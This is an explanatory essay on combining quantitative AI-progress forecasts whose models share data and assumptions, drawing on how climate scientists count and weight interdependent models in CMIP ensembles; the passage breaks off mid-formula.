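# Combining Models of AI Progress That Share Assumptions

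## What AI progress models predict and why averaging them can mislead

Quantitative models of AI progress use equations to turn measured trends and expert guesses into forecasts of when AI will be able to do a given kind of work, how fast it will improve after that, and how it will affect the economy. Research organisations, forecasting groups and academic economists have built many of them, and the results now shape what people in government and industry expect. Because none of the models has much of a track record, readers tend to look at several at once and feel reassured when the forecasts are close. That agreement is less reassuring the more the models have in common, and they often share a great deal, including data, equations and sometimes the same few people's guesses.

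Models of AI progress fall roughly into three kinds. Arrival-date models estimate a probability distribution over the year in which AI gains some ability. Their inputs are the growth of compute (the processing power used to train AI systems), the rate at which better algorithms get more out of that compute, and an estimate of how much compute the ability requires. Many of them use *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Takeoff models estimate the length of *takeoff*, the period in which AI moves from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Their inputs are the rate at which AI can replace human researchers, hardware costs, and gains in training efficiency. Economic-impact models use the share of work tasks exposed to AI and the savings on those tasks to estimate a change in productivity or GDP,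 often over ten years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, identifies Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report as the most influential compute-based model. Cotra used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity to work out how much compute would be enough, and got a median arrival date around 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model extended this approach to takeoff by adding the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes an economic model by Daron Acemoglu, who combined evidence on task exposure with estimates of cost savings and found modest gains over ten years. Some models fit more than one category. For example, the AI Futures Model, built by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicts both an arrival date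 and a takeoff.

### Different events in different units

Model outputs can only be averaged if they measure the same quantity, and these don't. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from the AI evaluation organisation METR, Thomas Kwa gets a median date of 2032 for AI to automate 99% of AI research and development. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Acemoglu's estimate of a total gain in US GDP of 0.93 to 1.16% over ten years, or 1.4 to 1.56% with a large investment boom. A takeoff model gives the number of years between two levels of ability. Ranking these models from "fast" to "slow" and settling somewhere in the middle is also a mistake, because it still averages a date, a percentage and a duration, only without showing the units.

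In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues separate three forecasting targets: the existence of a capability (some system can do the task, probably inside the company that built it), its operational deployment (people have built it into widely used products and workflows), and the onset of societal transformation (it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security). Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, and economists mostly forecast transformation. So a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Averaging their dates gives a midpoint in 2037, which is not a forecast of either event.

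It is hard to fix this by adding a standard delay to every capability date, because past delays have varied so much. Productivity gains in US manufacturing trailed electrification by two to four decades, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues point out that sufficiently capable AI might also speed up its own deployment. Still, forecasters clearly do expect some delay. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, economists expected AI in 2030 to be far more capable than present systems, but also expected US GDP, productivity and labour force participation to stay close to historical trends. Averaging economists' growth forecasts with engineers' capability forecasts would treat these expectations as a disagreement between two groups, even though the same economists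 hold both.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and the corresponding date for full automation of labour was 2116. The RAND review partly attributes this 69-year gap to deployment time, since full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but it also lists the gap among the framing effects that make surveys unreliable. Both probably contribute, in which case subtracting one date from the other doesn't give an estimate of deployment delay that can be used elsewhere.

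Even economic forecasts differ in what they measure. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth that range from 0.1% to 30%, and notes that some are for US GDP, one is for gross world product, and another is for productivity across 47 countries. Forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. A survey respondent who answers "2047", by contrast, has presumably allowed for some chance of regulation, recessions and wars.

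To combine models that predict different things, a forecaster can first choose an event, a deadline and a set of conditions, then get from each model a probability that the event happens by the deadline under those conditions. Some models can't provide this probability. A model of GDP that takes AI's abilities as given, for example, contains no information about when AI will automate research, so the forecaster should leave it out of the average for that question.

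*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also warns that under exponential or hyperbolic growth, uncertainty widens so fast that a mean or median may be of little use to decision-makers. Suppose one model predicts that algorithmic efficiency will double every year and another predicts that it will grow tenfold every year. After five years, the forecasts are 32 times and 100,000 times the starting level. Their mean is about 50,000 times, or half the faster forecast, because the slower forecast barely affects it.

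### Ensembles, uncertainties and pools

After the translation, several models of one event form an *ensemble*. METR's model and the AI Futures Model together make a small one. The *ensemble spread* is how far apart the outputs are. If three models give 2029, 2031 and 2036, the spread from earliest to latest is seven years. Nearly every ensemble in AI forecasting is an *ensemble of opportunity*, made of whatever models happen to exist. Nobody designed it to sample the possibilities, so its spread partly reflects who chose to build a model.

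Within a single model, *parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the numbers in the model's equations, with the equations themselves taken as given. METR's note gives an example from the AI Futures Model. That model used the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. One parameter governs whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially. The model also forecasts the arrival of the *Automated Coder*, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to Kwa, changing that one parameter could move the forecast from 2028 to 2049.

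*Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about which equations and mechanisms belong in the model. In the AI Futures Model, AI eventually takes over every coding task. In Kwa's model, the automated share of research, f, approaches 100% but never reaches it, and people remain the bottleneck throughout. The speedup from automation is 1/(1 − f), so automating half the work doubles the pace and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. Rerunning either model with new parameter values won't show what the other model's equations would predict.

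A choice of equation in one model can be a choice of parameter value in a more general one, so the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is not fixed. Kwa combines labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which enough of one input can always make up for a fixed supply of the other. The AI Futures Model uses a more general function with an adjustable substitution parameter. Setting that parameter to zero, which is within the range the model's builders find plausible, gives Cobb-Douglas.

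*Model dependence* is the tendency of models to err together because they share data, equations, code or judgments. For example, Kwa built METR's model as a simplification of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33, and acknowledges that the values are "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". Its path for compute after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. If that path overestimates compute, both models will give dates that are too early. This would be a *common error*, shared by every model in the ensemble, and could not be detected from the spread of their dates.

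Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification, which seems right. The small model leaves out the time horizon, makes several deliberately conservative assumptions, and still reaches near-complete automation in the early 2030s, so the large model's added complexity is probably not what produces an early date. But simplifying the model tests only the parts that were removed, not the inputs that both models share.

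Forecasters commonly combine models' probabilities for the same event in one of two ways. A *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights, 2% and 50% give 26%. A *log-odds pool* is a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to a weighted geometric mean of the odds. In the same example, the odds are 1 to 49 and 1 to 1, their geometric mean is 1 to 7, and the pooled probability is 12.5%. The log-odds pool gives confident forecasts more influence, and a single forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled probability zero.

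Neither formula accounts for where the forecasts came from. If two more teams publish variants of the 50% model and all four forecasts get equal weight, the linear pool rises from 26% to 38% and the log-odds pool from 12.5% to about 27%, although nobody has learned anything new about the event.

### The arithmetic of correlated errors

It is possible to say how much a group of dependent models is worth. Let n models each estimate the same quantity, say the year in which some ability arrives. Suppose each model's error has mean zero and variance s², and any two errors have correlation ρ (rho), so that their covariance is ρs². The error of the simple average is the average of the errors, and its variance is

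(1/n²) × [n·s² + n(n − 1)·ρs²] = s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The bracket contains n variances, one per model, and n(n − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of different models. The variance of the average is s²/n if ρ is 0, because the covariances are then zero, but it is s² if ρ is 1, so averaging a hundred models gives the same variance as using one.

Now ask how many independent models would give an equally precise average. For m independent models the variance is s²/m; setting that equal to the expression above gives the *effective number of models*:

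m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eight models with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 8/4.5, or about 1.8, models with independent errors. As n grows, the 1 in the denominator matters less and m approaches 1/ρ. For ρ = 0.5 that limit is 2, so even an unlimited number of these models would be equivalent to only two with independent errors.

| Correlation of errors | 2 models | 8 models | 30 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
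| 0 | 2 | 8 | 30 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The effective number comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which gives special attention to errors with a joint normal distribution and describes the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) revisits the result because people were surprised that another expert usually adds very little when their views correlate with those of the experts already consulted.

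Correlation also narrows the spread of forecasts, which may be the worse problem for anyone reading a chart of them. The error that all the models share moves every forecast by the same amount and doesn't change the distances between them, so the expected variance among the forecasts is s²(1 − ρ). Suppose eight models have errors with a standard deviation (s) of 4 years and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5. Their forecasts will then have a standard deviation of about 2.8 years. An analyst who mistakes this for the models' typical error and divides it by the square root of eight, as if the models were independent, will report a standard deviation of about 1 year for the average, when the true value is 3 years.

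Nobody knows ρ for models of AI progress, because estimating the correlation between the models' errors requires knowing those errors, and most of the events in question haven't happened. Studies of human experts give a rough idea of how large such correlations can get. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports a mean correlation of 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. If errors were correlated at 0.60, the thirteen forecasters would count as about 1.6 independent ones. However, these figures are correlations between the experts' judgments, not their errors. Good forecasters tend to agree because they are all following the truth, so the figures probably overstate ρ.

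The reasons Broomell and Budescu give for the correlations are safer to apply to AI forecasting: experts see the same basic information, have similar training, read the same public reports and discuss one another's views openly. The correlation between the pieces of information experts rely on is central to Broomell and Budescu's mathematical treatment. They also describe Robin Hogarth's 1978 result that a new expert who lowers the average correlation in a group adds more than one picked only for individual accuracy. For AI forecasting, that would favour a crude model built on unfamiliar data over another refinement of the usual model, provided the crude model is not too much less accurate.

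The formula is crude because it gives every model the same accuracy and every pair the same correlation, whereas real ensembles contain families of closely related models and a few outsiders. Climate scientists have weighting formulas for that case. Still, even the crude formula raises a problem for a common argument in writing about AI risk. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping several models of the same risk, and hold that confidence should rise when models built on different assumptions give similar estimates. This argument depends mostly on the assumptions being different, but the ensembles they have in mind consist of models with "slightly different" structures or parameters, and ρ will be high among such models. They do recognize that builders usually treat the parameters within a single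 model as independent with little justification, even though AI capabilities tend to rise together, and the same concern applies between models.

The RAND review also treats independence inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues call expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models independent methods, and therefore take their shared movement towards earlier dates as a stronger signal. Yet they also report that prediction markets shift after major model releases and that repeated surveys pick up events such as the release of GPT-3. Methods that respond to the same news are not independent in the sense the formula requires. A shift in all three is still better evidence than a shift in one, but weaker evidence than a shift in three independent methods would be. Elsewhere, they suggest that decision-makers look at the model of technological change behind each forecast instead of averaging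 forecasts as independent data points, which is more consistent with the formula.

### Why look at climate science

Climate scientists have faced these problems for longer. They have many models, built by groups that share components and sometimes whole blocks of code. The models project decades ahead, so nobody can wait for the results before deciding how far to trust the average. Jackson and colleagues also draw the comparison with climate science and point to Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it has predictive skill.

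The comparison with climate models is weaker where it depends on physics and on records. Climate models rest on known laws, such as the conservation of energy, and researchers can test them against long series of observations. AI forecasting has no equations that are as well established. The evidence Jackson and colleagues cite that Bayesian model averaging is well calibrated comes from weather forecasting, where the outcome is known within days. METR's note says that testing its model against the past is probably not feasible, because the model mainly describes AI automating AI research, and very little of that happened before 2025. Methods for spotting shared parts need only the models themselves, so they should transfer to AI fairly well. *Performance weighting*, which gives a model more influence the better it has matched past observations, is harder to apply to AI because there are far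 fewer observations to use.

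## Climate models that share code, and how to count them

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. It solves physical equations where it can, and uses approximations, called parameterizations, for processes too small or too poorly understood to calculate directly, such as cloud formation. Since the 1990s, research centres around the world have run their models on the same experiments and put the results in a shared archive through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The World Climate Research Programme coordinates the project, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the archive for its projections.

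*Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiments. Control runs show how much the climate varies by itself. Historical runs simulate the recent past. Some idealised runs double or quadruple carbon dioxide all at once, so that researchers can work out a model's *climate sensitivity*, the warming that follows from a doubling. Scenario runs start from a storyline about population, the economy and technology, and follow the resulting emissions to the end of the century. The centres run the same scenarios, so two projections for one scenario can't differ because of different guesses about emissions. AI forecasters have no common experiments like these, which is one reason their forecasts need so much translation before anyone can compare them.

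Any institution with the resources and interest can contribute to CMIP, which now offers more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes. Some are large, long-established centres, while others are newer groups that run adapted versions of existing models. Many centres submit several versions of one model. The archive is therefore an "ensemble of opportunity", a term climate scientists were already using for it in 2007.

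For a long time, assessments weighted every model in the archive equally. Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017), in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, call this practice "model democracy" and find it in earlier reports of the IPCC and the US National Climate Assessment. An obvious weakness is that a centre with four versions of its model gets four times the weight of a centre with one.

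### How models come to share parts

Sanderson and colleagues list the main components of 38 models from CMIP5, the project's fifth phase. Five of them show how parts spread between centres:

| Model | Country | Atmosphere | Land | Ocean | Sea ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCSM4 | United States | CAM4 | CLM4 | POP2 | CICE4 |
| CESM1-BGC | United States | CAM4 | CLM4 | POP2 | CICE4 |
| NorESM1-M | Norway | CAM4 | CLM4 | MICOM-HAMOCC | CICE |
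| BNU-ESM | China | CAM3.5 | CLM/BNU | MOM4.1 | CICE4.1 |
| ACCESS1-0 | Australia | HadGEM2 | MOSES | MOM4.1 | CICE4.1 |

The two American models have the same four components, and CESM1-BGC differs mainly in having an active carbon cycle. The Norwegian model combines the American atmosphere and land with a different ocean. The Australian model uses the atmosphere from HadGEM2, a British model, and the ocean from MOM, a model from the American laboratory GFDL. The Chinese model has the same ocean as the Australian one but an older version of the American atmosphere.

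Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015) found in *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble* that over a quarter of the models they studied used some version of CAM as their atmosphere. One model, FIO-ESM, has the same atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land code as CCSM4 and adds a scheme for ocean surface waves. Copying continued in later phases. Katzenberger and colleagues name one example, McICA, a method for calculating how radiation passes through clouds, which now appears in American, Canadian, British and Norwegian models.

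Climate modelling centres have good reason to share code. Models run to millions of lines, and a new component takes enormous effort to write, so it makes sense for a centre that specialises in oceans to borrow an atmosphere component that already works. Sharing becomes a problem when someone averages the results and treats each model as independent evidence.

### Measuring the dependence

The direct way to measure dependence would be to trace who copied what, but this is hard because many centres don't publish their code and each numbers versions in its own way. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, describes one attempt by Boé, who used version numbers to count shared components and found that sharing even one made two models' results measurably closer.

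Most researchers have worked from the output instead. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) clustered models by their patterns of surface temperature or precipitation in control runs. Their method joins the most similar models first, then joins the resulting groups, until all the models are in one tree. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did models with versions of the same atmosphere and successive versions of the same model. Because the clustering used only the output, this is fairly good evidence that shared ancestry affects results. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman extended the work to CMIP5 in *Climate model genealogy* (2013). The new models matched observations better than the old ones, but most were close descendants of their predecessors, and they complained that this interdependence "largely goes unnoticed". Other researchers have since drawn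 family trees from the history of the code itself. Stanley (2023) reports in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* that they propose using the trees to correct for shared code in studies of many models.

A tree shows which models are related, but not how many independent models the archive is equivalent to. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tried to estimate that number for 24 models from CMIP3. They compared each model's simulation of the climate of 1979 to 1999 with observations for 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloudiness and wind, which gave them an error map for each model and quantity. The maps looked alike, so they averaged them into a map of the common error, subtracted from each model's map the part that matched it, and checked how similar the remainders were.

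They used two methods. One examines how widely the correlations between errors at distant places scatter across the ensemble, since fewer independent models produce a wider scatter. The other takes the table of correlations between every pair of models and computes its eigenvalues λ, which measure how much of the variation lies along each of the table's independent directions. The effective number is then

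M = (Σλ)²/Σλ²

If the 24 error maps have nothing in common, all 24 eigenvalues equal 1 and M is 24²/24, or 24. If the maps are identical, one eigenvalue is 24, the others are zero, and M is 1. For the real models, the scatter method gave about 9 and the eigenvalue method about 7.5. With the common error left in, the eigenvalue method gave only 3 to 4.

Even the lower figure is too high for judging the precision of the ensemble's average. When every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the eigenvalue formula reduces to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ²), while the earlier formula, based on the variance of an average, uses ρ instead of ρ². For 24 models and a correlation of 0.5, the eigenvalue formula gives 3.6 and the variance formula gives 1.9. Researchers call both results the "effective number", so anyone using a published value in a calculation needs to check which formula produced it.

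Pennell and Reichler also removed six models that had a close relative from the same centre or with the same code, and the effective number rose by less than 10%. Obvious copies therefore account for only a small part of the dependence. Pennell and Reichler suggest that models are also alike because their builders choose similar resolutions, numerical methods and parameterizations. This suggests that removing near-duplicate AI forecasts will help less than one might hope if the remaining forecasters all reason in the same way.

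Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, object to what such a count would imply. If the CMIP3 models were equivalent to eight independent estimates of the truth, each as likely to fall above it as below, the chance of all eight falling on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. The models' range of climate sensitivity, 2.1 to 4.4 °C, would then contain the true value with about 99% confidence, as would their range for anything else they calculate. Annan and Hargreaves find this implausible, given the limitations that all climate models share. Their objection seems right, because Pennell and Reichler removed the models' common error before counting. The figure of about eight therefore describes how varied the models are around that error and doesn't measure its size.

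### Weighting models by independence

Getting a better average requires weighting the models, not just counting them. In 2015, Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell proposed a way to calculate the weights. Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti simplified it for the fourth US National Climate Assessment, and their version goes as follows.

The first step is to calculate the distance δ between two models. For each of twelve variables, including rainfall, air pressure and the temperature of the coldest night, this starts with the root-mean-square difference between the two models' maps of North America (the square root of the average squared difference across the map). Each difference is divided by its average over all pairs of models, so that variables in different units count equally, and δ is the sum of the twelve results.

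The second step converts distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−(δ/D)²)

Here D is the *radius of similarity*, which the analyst has to choose. Identical models have a similarity of 1. The similarity is 0.78 for models half a radius apart, 0.37 at one radius, and 0.02 at two radii. D therefore sets the distance beyond which two models count as separate.

Third, for each model i, add up its similarities to all the other models and add 1 for the model itself:

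R(i) = 1 + Σ S(i, j)

R(i) is roughly the number of times model i appears in the ensemble. The independence weight is the inverse, w(i) = 1/R(i), and the analyst then divides all the weights by their total so that they sum to 1. If an ensemble contains k identical copies of a model and no other model resembles them, each copy has R = k and a weight of 1/k before this division, so the copies together count as one model.

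In this example, models A and B are identical and project 3 °C of warming, while model C projects 5 °C. The table gives the weights before the final division, both when C is very far from A and B and when it is exactly one radius away.

| Model | Warming | R, C far away | Weight | R, C one radius away | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 °C | 2 | 0.50 | 2.37 | 0.42 |
| B | 3 °C | 2 | 0.50 | 2.37 | 0.42 |
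| C | 5 °C | 1 | 1.00 | 1.74 | 0.58 |
| Weighted mean | | | 4.0 °C | | 3.8 °C |

Sanderson and colleagues set two tests for a scheme of this kind. Adding a duplicate of a model already in the ensemble should change the result as little as possible, and so should adding a poor model.

The mean of A and C alone is 4 °C. Adding the duplicate B lowers the simple average to 3.67 °C. Independence weighting keeps the mean at 4 °C when C is far away, but when C is one radius away the mean falls to 3.8 °C, so the weights undo slightly less than half of the shift. The scheme therefore passes the duplicate test exactly only when the other models are clearly separate from the duplicated one.

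Independence weights don't help to pass the second test, because a very poor model is often unlike all the others and so keeps nearly its full weight. In the CMIP5 results, FGOALS-g2 had an independence weight of 0.97, although it was among the worst at reproducing the North American climate. The final weight is therefore the product of the independence weight and a performance weight.

Other methods also fail the duplicate test. Sanderson and colleagues point out that submitting an identical model twice would change the result of Bayesian model averaging. The pools of AI forecasts have the same fault, which independence weights would fix. In the earlier example, adding two variants of the 50% model raised the linear pool from 26% to 38%. If all three versions count as identical, each gets a third of one model's weight and the pool returns to 26%.

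The radius is the method's weak point because no theory determines it. For the National Climate Assessment, Sanderson and colleagues tuned it until the weights agreed with what they already knew about the models. A model with no known relatives should have a weight near 1, and each of n close variants should have about 1/n. The radius they chose gives 0.98 to HadCM3, which has no obvious duplicates, and about 0.36 to each of three variants of MPI-ESM, a German model. Each of four variants of GISS-E2, an American model, gets about 0.38, though the ideal would be 0.25. In the 2015 paper, Sanderson and colleagues had instead derived the radius from the spacing between neighbouring points in randomly generated ensembles. They summed the weights of 36 models to get an effective number of models, which was 22.5 with one plausible radius and 15.5 with a larger one.

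The weights can also understate dependence that is evident in the code. NorESM1-M uses the same atmosphere and land components as CCSM4, yet its independence weight is 0.83. Its different ocean component may make it behave differently. But the distance covers only the recent climate of North America, and a shared flaw in the atmosphere component might not show until the world is much warmer.

The weighting changed the projections for the National Climate Assessment only moderately, partly because centres tend to copy good models. The performance weights therefore raised many of the same models that the independence weights lowered. Sanderson and colleagues note that the unweighted CMIP5 ensemble already favoured more skilful models to some degree. They warn that this is not guaranteed in future, since one poor model with many copies could badly bias a simple average. It is even less safe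 to assume this in AI forecasting, where people may copy a model because it is famous or easy to run, long before anyone knows whether it is good.

### Alike because they are right?

A serious objection to weighting models by similarity is that climate models should resemble one another, because they all simulate the same planet. If two teams work separately and both get the climate right, their results will be nearly identical, and the scheme will halve their weights while a bad model keeps its full weight. Annan and Hargreaves raise this problem, citing two models, one from the French centre CNRM and one from GFDL, whose temperature maps are unusually similar although the models have no obvious common history. They think it would be wrong to penalise such a pair, since the similarity may reflect something true about the climate.

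Abramowitz and colleagues agree that similarity between models is an incomplete guide on its own. Models ought to agree where observations settle how a process works, and using the same standard equations of fluid flow is no reason to give two models less weight. The problem is models departing from reality in the same way, so one alternative is to define dependence as correlation between their errors.

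A little geometry shows when the two definitions agree. Let two models lie at the same distance L from the observations and at a distance d from each other. If these are ordinary straight-line distances, the correlation between the models' errors (measured around zero) is

ρ = 1 − d²/(2L²)

If d stays at 1, the models are equally alike in every case, and only their accuracy changes with L. The error correlation is 0.88 at L = 2, 0.5 at L = 1, and −1 at L = 0.5, where the models sit on opposite sides of the truth and their errors cancel in the average. Similarity is therefore a good sign of shared error when models are much closer to each other than to reality, but it becomes misleading once they get close to reality.

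CMIP5 models had not got that close. In 2015, Sanderson and colleagues treated the observations as one more point among the models. They found many pairs of models closer together than chance would explain, but no model that close to the observations. This gave them some confidence that they were not discarding models for converging on the truth. Anyone with observations to compare against can repeat this check. Abramowitz and colleagues say it is unclear what to do if models start to converge on the true climate.

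Researchers disagree about what an independent model would be, and the same formula gives a different error correlation under each view. In one view, which climate scientists call "truth plus error", each model is the truth plus its own random mistake. Independent models then have uncorrelated errors, and their average approaches reality as the ensemble grows. Annan and Hargreaves reject this view for climate models because the average of the real ensemble has a persistent bias. In the other view, reality is like one more draw from the same distribution as the models. Reality is then typically as far from each model as the models are from one another, so d equals L and the error correlation is 0.5. Abramowitz and colleagues report that two research teams reached this value for independent models, reasoning that every error is measured against the same observations.

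The effective number then stays below the limit of 2 given earlier, even if no centre has copied code from another. An ensemble without duplicates can therefore have an average that is not much better than a single member. Removing copies keeps some models from being overweighted, but it can't centre the ensemble on the truth.

Error correlation has its own drawback, which is that it requires observations. Annan and Hargreaves offer a definition that needs none. In probability theory, two events A and B are independent, given some background knowledge K, if learning B does not change the probability of A:

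P(A | B, K) = P(A | K)

They apply this to a researcher's predictions. Suppose the researcher knows the general spread of results in the ensemble and has to guess one model's output. If seeing a second model's output would not change the guess, the two models are independent for that researcher. Whether they are independent depends on what the researcher knows about the models' history, so two people may reasonably disagree. Independence in this sense is unrelated to either model's accuracy.

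To test the idea, Annan and Hargreaves took 25 simulations from CMIP3, including nine pairs from the same institute. Given one member of a pair, they tried to identify the other among 24 unlabelled simulations. A blind guess has about a 4% chance of being right. They ranked the 24 by distance from the known model, assigned probabilities in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and found that the right one typically got about 9%, a modest improvement. The third-nearest simulation gets 9% under this rule, so even simulations from the same institute were not always each other's closest match.

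They also found that a mixture of 60% ensemble average and 40% sibling predicted a model about 10% more accurately than the average alone. They derive a weight from α, the sibling's share of the best prediction, which is 0.4 here. Without the new model, its sibling already pulls the ensemble average towards itself, and the new model is likely to add α times that pull. To keep the total pull the same, each of the two models needs a weight of 1/(1 + α), which is 0.71 for α = 0.4 and one half for a perfect copy (α = 1).

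For a pair of models, this is the same formula as Sanderson's, with α in place of the similarity S. S measures how alike the two models' outputs turned out to be, while α is how alike someone who knows the models' origins should expect those outputs to be. The pair from CNRM and GFDL would lose weight with S but keep it with α.

For AI forecasts, expected likeness looks like the better basis. A climate model produces maps of many variables, and two unrelated models are unlikely to match on all of them by accident. A model of AI timelines may produce little more than a probability distribution over dates, and two models could easily reach a median of 2031 through unrelated reasoning. The models' histories are more informative. Someone who knows that Thomas Kwa built METR's model by simplifying the AI Futures Model would certainly use one to predict the other, so α for that pair is well above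 zero, though nobody has estimated it.

### What the guidance recommends

Abramowitz and colleagues doubt that a universal measure of dependence is possible, because two models may simulate rainfall almost identically and ocean currents quite differently. For general purposes, they recommend taking one model from each institution, which they call "institutional democracy". An analyst should also drop near-copies that come from different institutions, and keep a second model from the same institution if it is built on clearly different assumptions. The rule is crude, but in CMIP5 its results were reasonably close to those of more elaborate methods. Abramowitz and colleagues discourage weighting models without testing the weights on data that were not used to set them.

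Seven years later, Katzenberger and colleagues gave much the same advice. Their review, written mainly for researchers preparing to use the seventh phase of CMIP, found that the field still had no generally accepted definition of independence. They recommended choosing models that perform well and duplicate little information, and stating the selection criteria openly. Several versions from one centre distort an average most when the ensemble is small, as it usually is in AI forecasting. They also warned that weighting can favour a cluster of similar models with mainstream results and penalise an outlier that adds valuable information.

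Documentation did improve between the two reviews. Abramowitz and colleagues had called for a formal requirement that centres document how they build their models, and Katzenberger and colleagues report that CMIP6's reporting rules now make a thorough assessment of dependence possible. AI forecasters could do something similar with little effort by publishing with each model a list of where its equations, data and parameter values came from, and which values are guesses taken from another model.

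## Climate models that warmed too fast, and weighting by past performance

Climate scientists had known for years that their models were neither independent nor equally good, but the plain average still gave reasonable projections until CMIP6, the sixth phase of the intercomparison project. Some of the new models warmed much faster than the earlier generation and became known as "hot models". Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) reports that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by more than 5 °C in 18% of the CMIP6 models, and that 27% have a higher climate sensitivity than any model in CMIP5. In that article, a team led by Zeke Hausfather explained the argument of its comment in *Nature*, *Climate simulations* (2022).

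According to BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?*, the hot models simulated ice, water and clouds in more detail, which appears to have raised their warming. But the extra detail didn't necessarily make them more accurate. Hausfather's team point to studies in which the most sensitive models reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating that too. A large 2020 review, which combined the historical record, traces of ancient climates and the physics of individual processes, estimated a 90% chance that climate sensitivity is between 2.2 and 4.9 °C. About a fifth of the CMIP6 models lie outside that range.

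In earlier generations, the models' range of sensitivities happened to match the range from other evidence, so their spread was a fair guide to the uncertainty, although averaging did not guarantee this. When the mix of models changed, the mean and the upper end of the range rose, even though the other evidence pointed towards a narrower range. Guidance from an IPCC expert meeting (2010) had warned, while CMIP5 was being prepared, that more varied models would make a simple average "increasingly difficult to defend". By 2022, according to Carbon Brief, researchers were publishing comparisons of CMIP5 and CMIP6 in which the hot models caused some of the difference in climate impacts.

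### Dropping the hot models

The simplest remedy is to leave out models whose sensitivity conflicts with other evidence. Hausfather's team suggest screening models by their *transient climate response*, which is how much a model has warmed when gradually rising carbon dioxide reaches double its starting level. Keeping only models between 1.4 and 2.2 °C discards 40% of the ensemble, and the remaining models' average closely matches the warming that the IPCC assessed by other means. A similar screen based on the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide works about as well but discards 60%. The team would still use the hot models to study unlikely but severe outcomes, because a sensitivity above 5 °C remains possible.

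Other climate scientists objected to dropping any of the hot models. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) replied in *Nature* with the letter *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. *Regional Impacts Poorly Constrained by Climate Sensitivity* (2024) found no universal relationship between a model's sensitivity and several important regional changes. Its lead author, Ranjini Swaminathan, says in the Met Office's *Impact studies should include high-sensitivity climate models* that excluding models for their sensitivity could mean ignoring serious and realistic outcomes. Hausfather's team partly agree. They note that projected drought risk in the American Southwest is very uncertain but depends little on sensitivity, so a model that warms too fast may still be informative about rainfall.

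They therefore also recommend keeping every model and comparing them at the same *global warming level*, say 2 °C, regardless of the year each one reaches it. This separates the effects of 2 °C of warming from its timing, which needs its own estimate. The method works less well for effects that depend on how fast the warming happens. The same separation would be useful in AI forecasting, where a model could predict the automation of research far too early and still be informative about what follows it.

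### A formula for performance and independence

A screen gives each model a weight of one or zero. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, proposed a graded alternative based on the earlier work by Sanderson and colleagues. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, updated it and applied it to 33 CMIP6 models. The weight of model i is

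w(i) = exp(−(D(i)/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(δ(i, j)/σ_S)²))

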